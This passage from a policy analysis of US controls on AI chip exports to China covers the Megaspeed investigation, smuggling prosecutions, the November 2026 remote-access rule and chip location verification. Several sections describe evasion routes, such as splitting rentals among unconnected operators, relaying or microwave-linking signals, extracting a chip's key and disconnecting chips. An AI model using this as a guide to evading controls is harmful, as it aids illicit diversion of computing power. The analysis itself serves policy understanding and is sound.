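The Justice Department took over the lead, but the reason Commerce stopped is disputed. According to the unnamed official, Nvidia's general counsel told BIS staff in August 2025 that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given the company permission to contact them. The staff declined a meeting and forwarded the emails, and within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, mentions the two events together in its headline. The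 emails did come before the pause, but that doesn't mean they caused it, and the same reporting attributes the pause to a request from the Justice Department. Prosecutors who open a criminal case often ask a regulator to pause its own inquiry so that it doesn't interfere with theirs.

Singapore's government asked for American help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". BIS depends on the local police to enter a building in Singapore, so withholding information from them would have weakened the American investigation too.

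BIS was also slow to blacklist Megaspeed, adding it to the Entity List seventeen months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it. In that time, Nvidia's own list did not bind other sellers. Investigators may delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but that reason became much weaker in October 2025, when The New York Times reported that federal investigators were examining the company. President Trump said his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, "might have delayed it".

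The listing requires a licence for anything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) pointed out that BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diversion, and did not find that any diversion had taken place. Prosecutors went further two weeks later, but they must still prove their case beyond reasonable doubt.

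### Allegations of spying, and the denials

In late October 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had concluded that Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing and had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, to whom she is not related. The spying allegation is unproved and rests on unnamed officials and documents the government has not released. China denies it. The relationship matters to the export investigation because she had run a company under federal investigation while he ran its supplier, and because he acknowledged that the relationship continued after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

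Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" that it had illicitly exported chips to China. In November 2026 it promised to cooperate and hired an American law firm to carry out a census of its chips. An accurate census would show which chips Megaspeed holds now, but the firm would have to compare it with complete purchase records to learn which chips Megaspeed held earlier.

Nvidia says it complied with the export rules. Prosecutors have not accused the company or Jensen Huang of taking part in the alleged scheme, and a Justice Department official said on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by either (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

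Huang's account changed within two days, as *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) found by comparing his written statements. On 1 December, he told two House committees that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. For the Senate on 3 December, he wrote only that he had not believed it was doing so. At the hearing, he said he believed that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. He thus conceded that diversion happens but left open whether Megaspeed did it.

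### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

The joint statement reported seventeen defendants in six investigations since the Trump administration took office. The table lists four of the cases, with the amounts prosecutors alleged.

| Charges announced | Court district | Alleged goods or payments |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | California | chips worth millions of dollars |
| November 2025 | Florida | about $3.9 million in payments; 400 A100s exported |
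| December 2025 | Texas | at least $160 million of H100s and H200s |
| March 2026, expanded in December | New York | $2.5 billion of servers, at least $510 million of them diverted in a few weeks of 2025 |

In the Texas case, a company and its owner had already pleaded guilty when prosecutors announced the charges. The New York case is far larger, and its defendants are more prominent in the industry. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, and served on its board and as its senior vice president for business development. Prosecutors say that he and a colleague, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, used a company in Southeast Asia as a front to order servers that needed a licence for export to China. The main charge carries up to 20 years in prison, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. Liaw is awaiting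 trial and Chang is at large.

The December indictment added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen whom the department calls a fugitive. Prosecutors allege that he paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged for the servers to be shipped to China. They also allege that one of his companies makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems. If prosecutors prove this, the case will link diverted chips to a military supplier, but it would still not show what anyone used the chips for.

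Prosecutors announced another case in March 2026, over attempts to ship AI servers. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* used a model number to identify the servers as probably Super Micro's. The purchase order dated from December 2023, more than two years before the charges. The chips in a case that old may be a generation behind by the time it reaches court, so prosecutions do more to deter later smugglers than to recover the computing power already lost.

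The departments also cite an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties across all export control cases compared with the Biden administration. A few large settlements could produce such an increase, so it is weak evidence about the share of diverted chips that BIS catches.

### How many chips smugglers divert

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gives the most widely cited estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024: between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Grunewald and Fist based the estimate on public reports of smuggling and allowed a wide margin for unreported deals. The median is higher than the roughly 89,000 H200s that Nvidia could have sold to China under licence between August and October 2026.

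The prosecutions offer a rough check. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the $510 million in the New York case and the $160 million in the Texas case come to about 17,000 chips. If all $2.5 billion of servers in the New York case went to China, the total rises to about 67,000 chips over roughly two years.

To estimate the whole trade from these cases, an analyst must divide by the share that investigators catch, which nobody knows. The total would be 340,000 chips if the cases cover 17,000 and investigators catch 5 per cent, or 134,000 if the cases cover 67,000 and investigators catch half. The cases do make the low end of the range hard to believe for later years, because the $510 million from a few weeks of 2025 buys about 13,000 chips, more than the low estimate for all of 2024.

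Adding Megaspeed's purchases to the servers in the New York case may count some chips twice, because prosecutors say the defendants were buying partly for Megaspeed. Evidence that a Chinese model was trained on Blackwell chips doesn't prove that the chips were diverted, because the developer could have rented them abroad.

### The May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries

A Chinese company would not need to smuggle chips if its subsidiary in another country could buy them without a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced the 2023 licence requirement, which was based on where a company was headquartered, with a worldwide one, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement. For the next year, exporters could interpret the remaining rules in two ways.

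Some could argue that BIS had left a gap, because the requirement printed in the regulations was the worldwide one, which BIS had promised not to enforce. No enforceable text then seemed to cover a Beijing company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Others could argue that BIS had given up only what the AI Diffusion Rule added, so the 2023 requirement had never lapsed. BIS took the second position in its guidance of 31 May 2026, which it presented as confirming an existing duty.

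A company that sold to such a subsidiary without a licence in the preceding year broke the law if BIS was confirming an existing requirement, but not if it was closing a gap. BIS's reading fits the purpose of the 2023 requirement better, and nothing in the 2025 announcement suggested that Washington wanted to let Chinese companies buy freely abroad. But criminal liability requires a wilful violation, and a defendant could point to a year of public uncertainty. An estimate of China's computing power should count any chips sold this way during that year, whether or not the sales were lawful.

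The guidance covers buyers with a headquarters or parent company in China, but does not by itself cover an independent Singapore company whose customers are Chinese. BIS would have to show who ultimately controls such a company, or that the seller knew the chips would go on to a forbidden user. Huang described the same difficulty from the seller's side when he told senators that the users of rented chips were "not my customers".

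### What diversion does to a threat assessment

In the power-grid example, the company had a 24 per cent chance of getting enough computing power by buying or renting. Diversion adds a third route. If the company also has a 15 per cent chance of getting diverted chips, its overall chance rises to 1 − (0.76 × 0.85), or 35 per cent, assuming the routes are independent. They might not be, because a single data-centre company could offer both rental and resale, and an investigation that shut it down would close two routes at once.

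The company's computing power also becomes a range instead of a figure. It needs a million chip-days. Suppose it has 2,000 lawful chips, and analysts think diversion has added none, 3,000 or 8,000:

| Diverted chips | Probability | Total chips | Days to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 2,000 | 500 |
| 3,000 | 30% | 5,000 | 200 |
| 8,000 | 20% | 10,000 | 100 |

If the electricity companies need 300 days to repair their systems, they have an even chance of finishing before the attacker. An analyst who counts only lawful chips will predict that the attacker needs 500 days and tell the companies they are safe. An analyst who uses the average number of chips, 4,500, will predict 222 days and tell them they are too late. Both analysts leave out the chance that the attacker finishes first, which the companies need to know.

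Most risk models include sellers as a safeguard because they check their customers. The New York case is a reason to model their staff as a possible route for diversion too. Suppose a seller's check misses 20 per cent of bad buyers and a later inspection misses 25 per cent. If the two work independently, 5 per cent of bad buyers get past both. If 10 per cent of bad buyers have help from inside the seller, and both checks fail when they do, the share that gets through rises to 14.5 per cent, even though the checks work as well as before on all other buyers.

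Senior staff also know things a foreign government would want, such as product plans, customer lists and the state of licence talks. Lawmakers said Jensen Huang told them he had left his phones and computers with Alice Huang and had no indication that anyone had taken anything from the devices. He also told the Senate that he never gave her confidential information. An analyst can accept both statements and still count a supplier's executives among an intelligence service's possible targets.

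Nvidia has since formed its board committee on export controls, and it is hiring a chief compliance officer who will report to a different board committee. It is also expanding a tool for locating its chips, though some customers or countries may refuse it. But its chief security officer now reports directly to Huang, while a separate committee of independent directors is still investigating the reported foreign intelligence effort against him.

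## The November 2026 rule on renting computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent chips in Malaysia lawfully instead of smuggling them, even if BIS would never have let it buy them. BIS restricted such rentals in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, and it tightens the checks that foundries make on some chip designers.

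### Why renting was lawful

A customer who rents computing power sends data and programs over a network and receives the results, while the chips stay where they are. BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 left such services outside the EAR. BIS treated hosted software much the same way, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A foreigner could use a program on an American server without it counting as an export, as long as they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

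The distinction mattered little in 2009, when BIS had no special controls on AI chips. After October 2022, a company in Shanghai could train a model on H100s in Malaysia, download the finished weights and run them at home. The only disadvantage compared with owning the hardware was that the provider could cut off its access. In May 2025, BIS warned that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a customer was training models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but ordinary commercial training still didn't require one.

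Public figures give only a rough idea of how much computing power Chinese companies rented. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company, was to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought for a data centre in Jakarta. Lending is the best available guide for the region as a whole. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites Bloomberg data showing that loans to Asia-Pacific data-centre companies grew from almost nothing in 2023 to more than $49 billion, as operators built sites in Southeast Asia where Chinese companies could rent American chips.

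The Chinese share of that lending is uncertain. The French bank Natixis attributes $3.6 billion of Southeast Asia's $48 billion in syndicated data-centre loans to projects with Chinese owners and tenants, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). That would buy 90,000 chips at $40,000 each, though some of the money pays for buildings and borrowers add their own funds. One pending loan of $6.6 billion is partly for sites that ByteDance uses, so the Natixis figure probably leaves out much of this lending.

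### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had started on the same problem earlier. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would amend the 2018 Act to let BIS control remote access to an item as well as its export. It then went to the Senate and had not become law when BIS issued its own rule ten months later.

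BIS lacked that power, so it wrote a rule about the chips themselves. The seller of a chip needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chip to serve Chinese companies on a large scale. Using a chip over a network is still not an export, so the Wiley Rein alert describes the old position as much narrower but not entirely overturned.

BIS describes the new control as one on overseas data centres, and delivering a chip from one American city to another is not an export. On its face, the rule therefore doesn't apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. A statute on remote access could cover that case, and a later administration could not repeal it by issuing another rule.

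### How the new section works

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. It covers the chips in 3A090, the computers in 4A090, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS set no minimum share of American content for the control to apply, so a covered chip remains covered after someone builds it into a foreign-made server.

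An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the relevant chips. BIS presumes that the exporter has this knowledge, as Faisal notes, if a foreign data centre can't or won't disclose who owns it, so the exporter can't protect itself by accepting an incomplete form.

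As with purchases, the customer's nationality depends on where it and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of owners, are headquartered. The rule also covers indirect access. If a Thai operator rents 1,000 H100s to an independent Singapore reseller, which rents them to a company in Hangzhou, the operator is still providing computing power to a Chinese company. The rule therefore covers independent middlemen, which the May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries did not cover by itself.

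A data centre that had no Chinese customers when its chips arrived may take some on later. Under the EAR, a change of use within a foreign country counts as a transfer, so the owner or operator then needs its own licence, even if it had no part in the original sale.

A service already running before the rule has no such change of use. BIS instead gave these operators 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker for an operator that is content to rent out the chips it has until they wear out.

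BIS will judge applications case by case. It is stricter about purchases, and a Chinese company that wants to buy a B200 for its own site abroad faces a presumption of denial. BIS could therefore license a provider to rent out chips that it would refuse to let the customer own. There is some logic to this difference, since a provider can report what its customer does and end the contract.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, need no licence.

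### Five countries and the American exception

Under the second part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The rule also restores the older licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the AI Diffusion Rule had merged into a worldwide system.

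Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement. The exporter must report these shipments, and *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the reports are monthly. The exemption does not cover section 744.24, so an American cloud company still needs a licence to serve large Chinese tenants. The table shows how the two requirements combine for new chips.

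| Operator and site | Chinese tenants use | Licence because of the country | Licence because of the tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company, Malaysia | nothing | no | no |
| Malaysian company, Malaysia | nothing | yes | no |
| Malaysian company, Malaysia | 500 H100s | yes | no |
| Malaysian company, Malaysia | 1,000 H100s | yes | yes |
| American company, South Korea | 1,000 H100s | no | yes |

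BIS also put pressure on governments. If a country tolerates evasion, BIS may restrict imports from it, require more licences or downgrade its status in the export control system. BIS could also add foreign companies involved in the evasion to the Entity List.

### Foundries

A company that can't buy or rent Nvidia's chips might design its own and have a foundry make them. BIS already required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip belonged in 3A090.a. The November rule removes some ways to rebut that presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a place to which AI chip exports need a licence. The same applies to companies that package chips.

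Designers that BIS has "approved" or "authorized" still have an easier route. ArentFox Schiff's *Taking Stock* explains that authorised designers must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of close US partners, and must not have a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country. Since 13 April 2026, a designer has counted as authorised only if it applied for approval within the past 180 days. Singapore is in neither group, so an honest start-up there has fewer ways than before to prove that its chip is harmless. BIS wants more oversight of such designers because a foundry cannot easily tell who will end up with a chip. TSMC's wafers had already reached Huawei through another designer.

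### The threshold in chips

Dividing 12 million by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips a data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips at or below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |

The 758th H100 or the 334th B200 therefore triggers the requirement. An operator can rent out four of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks without triggering it, but a fifth would.

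These are small clusters by the standards of leading developers. The Jakarta site's 2,300 Blackwell chips would come to about seven times the threshold. Huawei's campus at Horinger has roughly 107 times the threshold, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 has more than 1,900 times. Work that Colossus 2 could finish in a day would take 757 H100s more than five years.

A cluster below the threshold can still train a useful model. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours to train V3 on its 2,048 H800s. On 757 chips of the same speed, training would take about 153 days instead of 57. V3 was close to the best models available at the end of 2024, and training methods have improved since. The threshold keeps rented computing power far below what a frontier model needs in 2026, but a company willing to wait could use it to match the best models of two years earlier.

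The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let each recipient in many countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year as a low-risk quantity, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new threshold, although the old limit applied to one buyer's annual deliveries and the new one applies to the capacity that Chinese tenants use.

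### Splitting the work among landlords

To stop operators from dividing a large cluster among several buildings, BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two data halls on opposite sides of a road would normally count together if they work as one system, and sites in different countries might too.

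Computing power rented from independent operators is harder to add up. In the power-grid example, the company needs 10,000 chips for 100 days. It could rent just under 758 H100s from each of fourteen unconnected operators, none of which would need a licence under section 744.24. Training one model across fourteen sites would be slow, because the connections between cities carry far less data than the cables inside a rack.

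Running copies of a finished model would be much easier than training one. If each H100 ran the 70-billion-weight model used earlier at a tenth of its arithmetic ceiling of 14,100 tokens per second, 757 chips would write about a million tokens per second. With short conversations, that is enough for more than 25,000 copies writing 40 tokens per second each. BIS says it wants to limit both, but its threshold hampers training much more.

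In the example, if the rule cuts the company's chance of renting enough chips from 20 to 8 per cent, the chance that at least one route works still falls from 35 to 26 per cent. But some companies that would have rented chips may turn to smugglers instead. If that raises the chance of diversion from 15 to 20 per cent, the overall chance rises to 30 per cent and the rule loses almost half its effect.

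### Lenders reacted first

Most companies that rent out AI chips borrow to buy them, and lenders expect to be repaid from the tenants' rent. Without a licence, a company may be unable to get the chips or rent them to a tenant. Banks therefore began to apply the rule before BIS had announced a decision on any licence application under it.

| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
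| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | some lenders waiting, new compliance terms |
| Zankore | up to $3.1 billion | none named | no money drawn, sale to further lenders stalled |
| Aolani | $480 million | ByteDance | several banks reassessing |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba | one bank declined |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent | one credit fund stepped back |

The GMI Cloud loan was for Nvidia chips at a Thai site, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause to the Bridge loan making the borrower responsible for complying with US export controls. A breach could let the lenders declare a default. Dina (2026) notes in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* that Bridge once supplied Megaspeed.

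Zankore is an Indonesian company that Indosat, Nokia and Nvidia are developing together. Its lenders are asking whether it can lawfully bring the chips into Indonesia, and what happens if the US government delays or withdraws a licence. So the five-country requirement can hold up a project that no Chinese customer has publicly joined.

This does not amount to a collapse in lending. Faisal found no report of a cancelled deal by late November, and Dealogic figures cited by AsiaOne show that Asia-Pacific borrowers raised $36.9 billion for data centres in the year to 2 December, 45 per cent more than in 2025. Most of that total came from deals made before the rule. Singapore loan bankers expect financing for chips in Southeast Asia to slow by six to twelve months. CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) reports that DayOne, ByteDance's largest data-centre supplier, has paused its plan to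 list its shares in the United States.

### What operators and tenants will have to change

Operators will need to know much more about their tenants. Manoj Purush, who runs the Singapore office of the law firm Reed Smith, told Reuters that data centres may ask customers to say who will use the computing power, report changes in ownership or use, and help with licence applications. Lenders may refuse to release money for chips until the borrower has its licence. If a large tenant leaves, the operator may still owe money for construction, reserved electricity and interest.

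Some operators will probably cap their Chinese business below 12 million TPP. Others may put it in a separate site to avoid complicating the rest of their business, as Morrison Foerster suggests considering. The law firm Katten told clients that the main risk comes from a data centre's mix of customers, more than from its location.

PaleBlueDot, a California company, is seeking about $600 million for a site in South Korea to serve Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. South Korea is not one of the five countries, and an American company would be exempt from that requirement anyway. Lenders are still asking whether the company needs a licence, because section 744.24 applies everywhere. The answer may depend on whether Xiaohongshu wants the chips for recommending posts or for training language models.

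Chinese tenants have few good alternatives. They can ask their landlords to apply for licences, spread small contracts among unconnected operators, or look for capacity in the United States. They can also move work back to China, but Huawei has more domestic orders than it can fill. ByteDance and Tencent already faced Beijing's limits on H200 imports and BIS's presumption of denial for their own sites abroad, and large-scale renting abroad now also needs a licence.

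### BIS's reasons and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls. The strongest argument for it is that a Chinese company already needed a licence to own advanced chips abroad, and could do much the same harm by renting them.

Even critics who accept that argument can find the rule hard to follow. For instance, it is unclear whether BIS will add up the chips used by separate Chinese tenants. Three tenants with 300 H100s each use 900 in total, which is over the threshold, though none is near it alone. BIS's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describe a limit on what a data centre provides to "companies", so a cautious operator will count the tenants together. It is also unclear which sites count as linked, because most cloud companies copy some data between their buildings.

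The legal status of earlier deployments is also in dispute. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about it "contestable". Operators who signed contracts while the 2009 and 2014 opinions stood had good reason to think they were acting lawfully, and a court might well agree.

Delay is probably the largest cost. An operator that would have rented out 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each loses about $88 million in revenue if a licence takes six months. American cloud companies in the same five countries avoid the country-based wait, which gives them an advantage over local competitors that has little to do with how carefully either group checks its tenants. BIS can answer that American companies are easier to investigate and punish.

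Listing Southeast Asian countries is easier to defend than listing Brazil, because prosecutors say smugglers used a front company in Southeast Asia and many Chinese companies rent chips there. Brazil may be on the list because TikTok, which ByteDance founded, has announced a very large data centre in the state of Ceará. Smugglers could also switch to countries that are not on the list, though BIS can extend it quickly.

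Enforcement will be hardest for small clusters. Renting leaves no customs record, and 758 H100s in their servers draw about one megawatt, or about 1 per cent of the power of a 100-megawatt site. An inspector would need the operator's own records to find them. The exemption for recommender systems also makes enforcement harder, because the same chips can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night. A tenant with 20,000 chips is much easier to find, because it needs large loans and power contracts, which leave records. The rule should therefore work better against large training runs than against many small rentals.

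BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which BIS will have to enforce. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, according to Stan. The officials who know most about enforcing such rules may have had limited influence on this one, although being written outside BIS does not make it unlawful.

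### What comments could change

Companies and governments can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027. The rule stays in force in the meantime, and BIS doesn't have to change anything.

Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as points for industry to raise. BIS could raise the threshold to the earlier rule's 26.9 million TPP, which would allow about 1,700 H100s. It could also count each tenant separately. That would help operators with many small Chinese customers, but it would let a Chinese group split its work among subsidiaries unless BIS counted them together. Comments could also ask for stricter rules, such as a lower limit on running models or a duty to report Chinese tenants below the threshold.

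Operators with existing Chinese tenants have the least time. They must have obtained a licence, not merely applied for one, by 17 February, only 29 days after comments close. Withdrawing the rule might not restore the old market quickly. Analysts at the rating agency S&P wrote on 24 November that lenders and operators would probably stay cautious even if Washington withdrew it the next day, because they had seen how far US policy could reach.

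## The Chip Security Act and chips that report their location

Once an advanced chip has left the United States, BIS relies mostly on the owner's records and occasional inspections to learn where it is. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would make the Commerce Department require a better way to check a chip's location. One option is to time the chip's reply to a message from a server, because a fast enough reply shows that the chip cannot be far away. As of 9 December 2026 the bill was not law, but negotiators had included it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

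### What the bill would require

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsors a Senate version. As introduced, the bill applied to chips in ECCN 3A090, computers in 4A090 and a few closely related entries. These entries cover data-centre chips such as the H200 and B200, but not the processors in phones or ordinary laptops.

The House drafts gave the Commerce Department more time than the Senate bill, and eventually more choice.

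| Version | Deadline after enactment | What exported chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | 180 days | location verification |
| House text, August 2025 | one year | a mechanism that permits location verification |
| House committee text, March 2026 | one year | a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted the chip |

The August text from the US House of Representatives (2025) required the mechanism to be in place before export. The March text is looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that this version counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a security mechanism and lets the Commerce Department choose the method. The department could therefore comply without making any chip report its location. The negotiations over the defence bill seem to have kept that option, since *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales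 to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring.

Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator could prepare for them. Prosecutors in the New York smuggling case allege that the conspirators got dummy servers past US inspectors, which supports her objection. The Commerce Department could address it by conducting unannounced audits.

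The Senate bill would also require licensed exporters to tell the department if someone diverted a chip or tampered with it, or if it turned up outside its licensed location, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Stronger protections could follow in a later phase.

### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the charges against Super Micro's co-founder. WTFVote's *Chip Security Act* lists the vote as 42 to 0. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reports that Senate negotiators prepared in July to add the Chip Security Act to their defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

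On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, shortly before opening the hearing with Jensen Huang. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill five days later. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote the same week. The Senate must also pass the same text, and the President must sign it, before the one-year deadline or any other begins.

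The executive branch has taken some steps without a statute. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Commerce Department and others explore using location verification features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. A month later, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some server shipments they thought smugglers might divert. Such devices can help investigators follow a suspicious delivery, but they can't be used to monitor hundreds of thousands of chips for years.

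BIS could probably make location checks a licence condition under its existing powers, since it already makes H200 licences depend on laboratory tests and customer screening. A statute would require BIS to do so, and a later administration could not remove that requirement by rewriting a rule.

### How a server limits a chip's distance

The leading method for locating a chip relies on a secret key inside the chip and the speed of light. Many modern AI chips contain a unique cryptographic key, which they use to prove their identity. A trusted "landmark" server at a known position can use this key to help check the chip's location.

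1. The server generates a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

The last step uses this formula:

maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − signing time) ÷ 2

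Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds and signing takes almost no time, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. If signing takes 1 millisecond and the server doesn't subtract it, the limit is still valid but 100 kilometres looser than necessary.

Suppose BIS has licensed a chip for a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. A server in Singapore receives the chip's reply in 1 millisecond, which puts the chip within 100 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre.

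A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer, because the chip can't sign the random number before receiving it. Replaying an earlier reply doesn't work because the server sends a new number each time. The smuggler could use a computer in Johor to forward the messages to a chip in Shenzhen, but the trip between the two cities would still delay the reply.

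The formula also assumes a signal speed. If that is the speed of light in fibre, a smuggler could use a chain of microwave links to keep a chip farther away than the calculated limit, because radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond.

| Round trip | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 3 milliseconds | 300 km | 450 km |
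| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 26 milliseconds | 2,600 km | 3,900 km |

A cautious regulator would use the right-hand column wherever the difference could matter.

A measurement from one server shows only that the chip is somewhere inside a circle around that server. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that measurements from several servers narrow this to the region where the circles overlap. A single server can rule out China only if the circle's radius is smaller than the server's distance from the Chinese border. If the server is 300 kilometres from the border, the chip's reply must arrive within 3 milliseconds, assuming the signal travels at fibre speed.

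Real networks make the test harder for honest owners to pass. Cables seldom run straight, and equipment along the way adds delay. If the route to a lawful chip 200 kilometres from that server is twice as long as the straight line, the reply takes 4 milliseconds and the chip fails. Putting servers close to the data centres would remedy this. Brass and Aarne, whose 2024 study is the most detailed on the method, thought several dozen would be enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites their estimate that setting up and maintaining the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. That is less than the price of 25 chips at $40,000 each.

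The method also assumes that the key stays secret. If a smuggler extracts it, a computer in Johor can sign the server's messages while the chip works in Shenzhen. Researchers have looked for a second form of identification that would be harder to copy. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores one based on the individual chip's characteristics.

### What tests have established

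There is little evidence from practice. A rudimentary version of the method has worked on Nvidia's H100, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). This shows that a chip already on the market can take part in the exchange, but not how well the method would resist a well-funded owner with a reason to cheat.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is good enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, since Kuala Lumpur is some 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese mainland, but not to reliably tell two neighbouring data centres apart. Location checks also can't identify the customer. A chip in Johor reports the same location whether its user is in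 Kuala Lumpur or Beijing, so the checks don't help enforce the November 2026 rule on rented computing power.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said to him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Nvidia later decided to require some customers to use its own location software, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for its newest chips.

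A smuggler's easiest defence is to disconnect the chip. Regulators would then have to decide how to interpret a missed report, because legally held chips also stop reporting when they break or when an operator isolates them from the internet. Suppose 100,000 chips should report every month, smugglers have taken and disconnected 500, and 2 per cent of the rest miss a report for innocent reasons. About 2,490 chips would miss a report, and about one in five of those would be smuggled. The smuggling would be easier to detect if all 500 came from one site, because a single data centre losing hundreds of chips at once stands out.

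Even with such false alarms, the method would be much better than opening a sample of machines by hand, because a landmark server can query every connected chip and a replica has no key to sign with.

### The effect on the power-grid example

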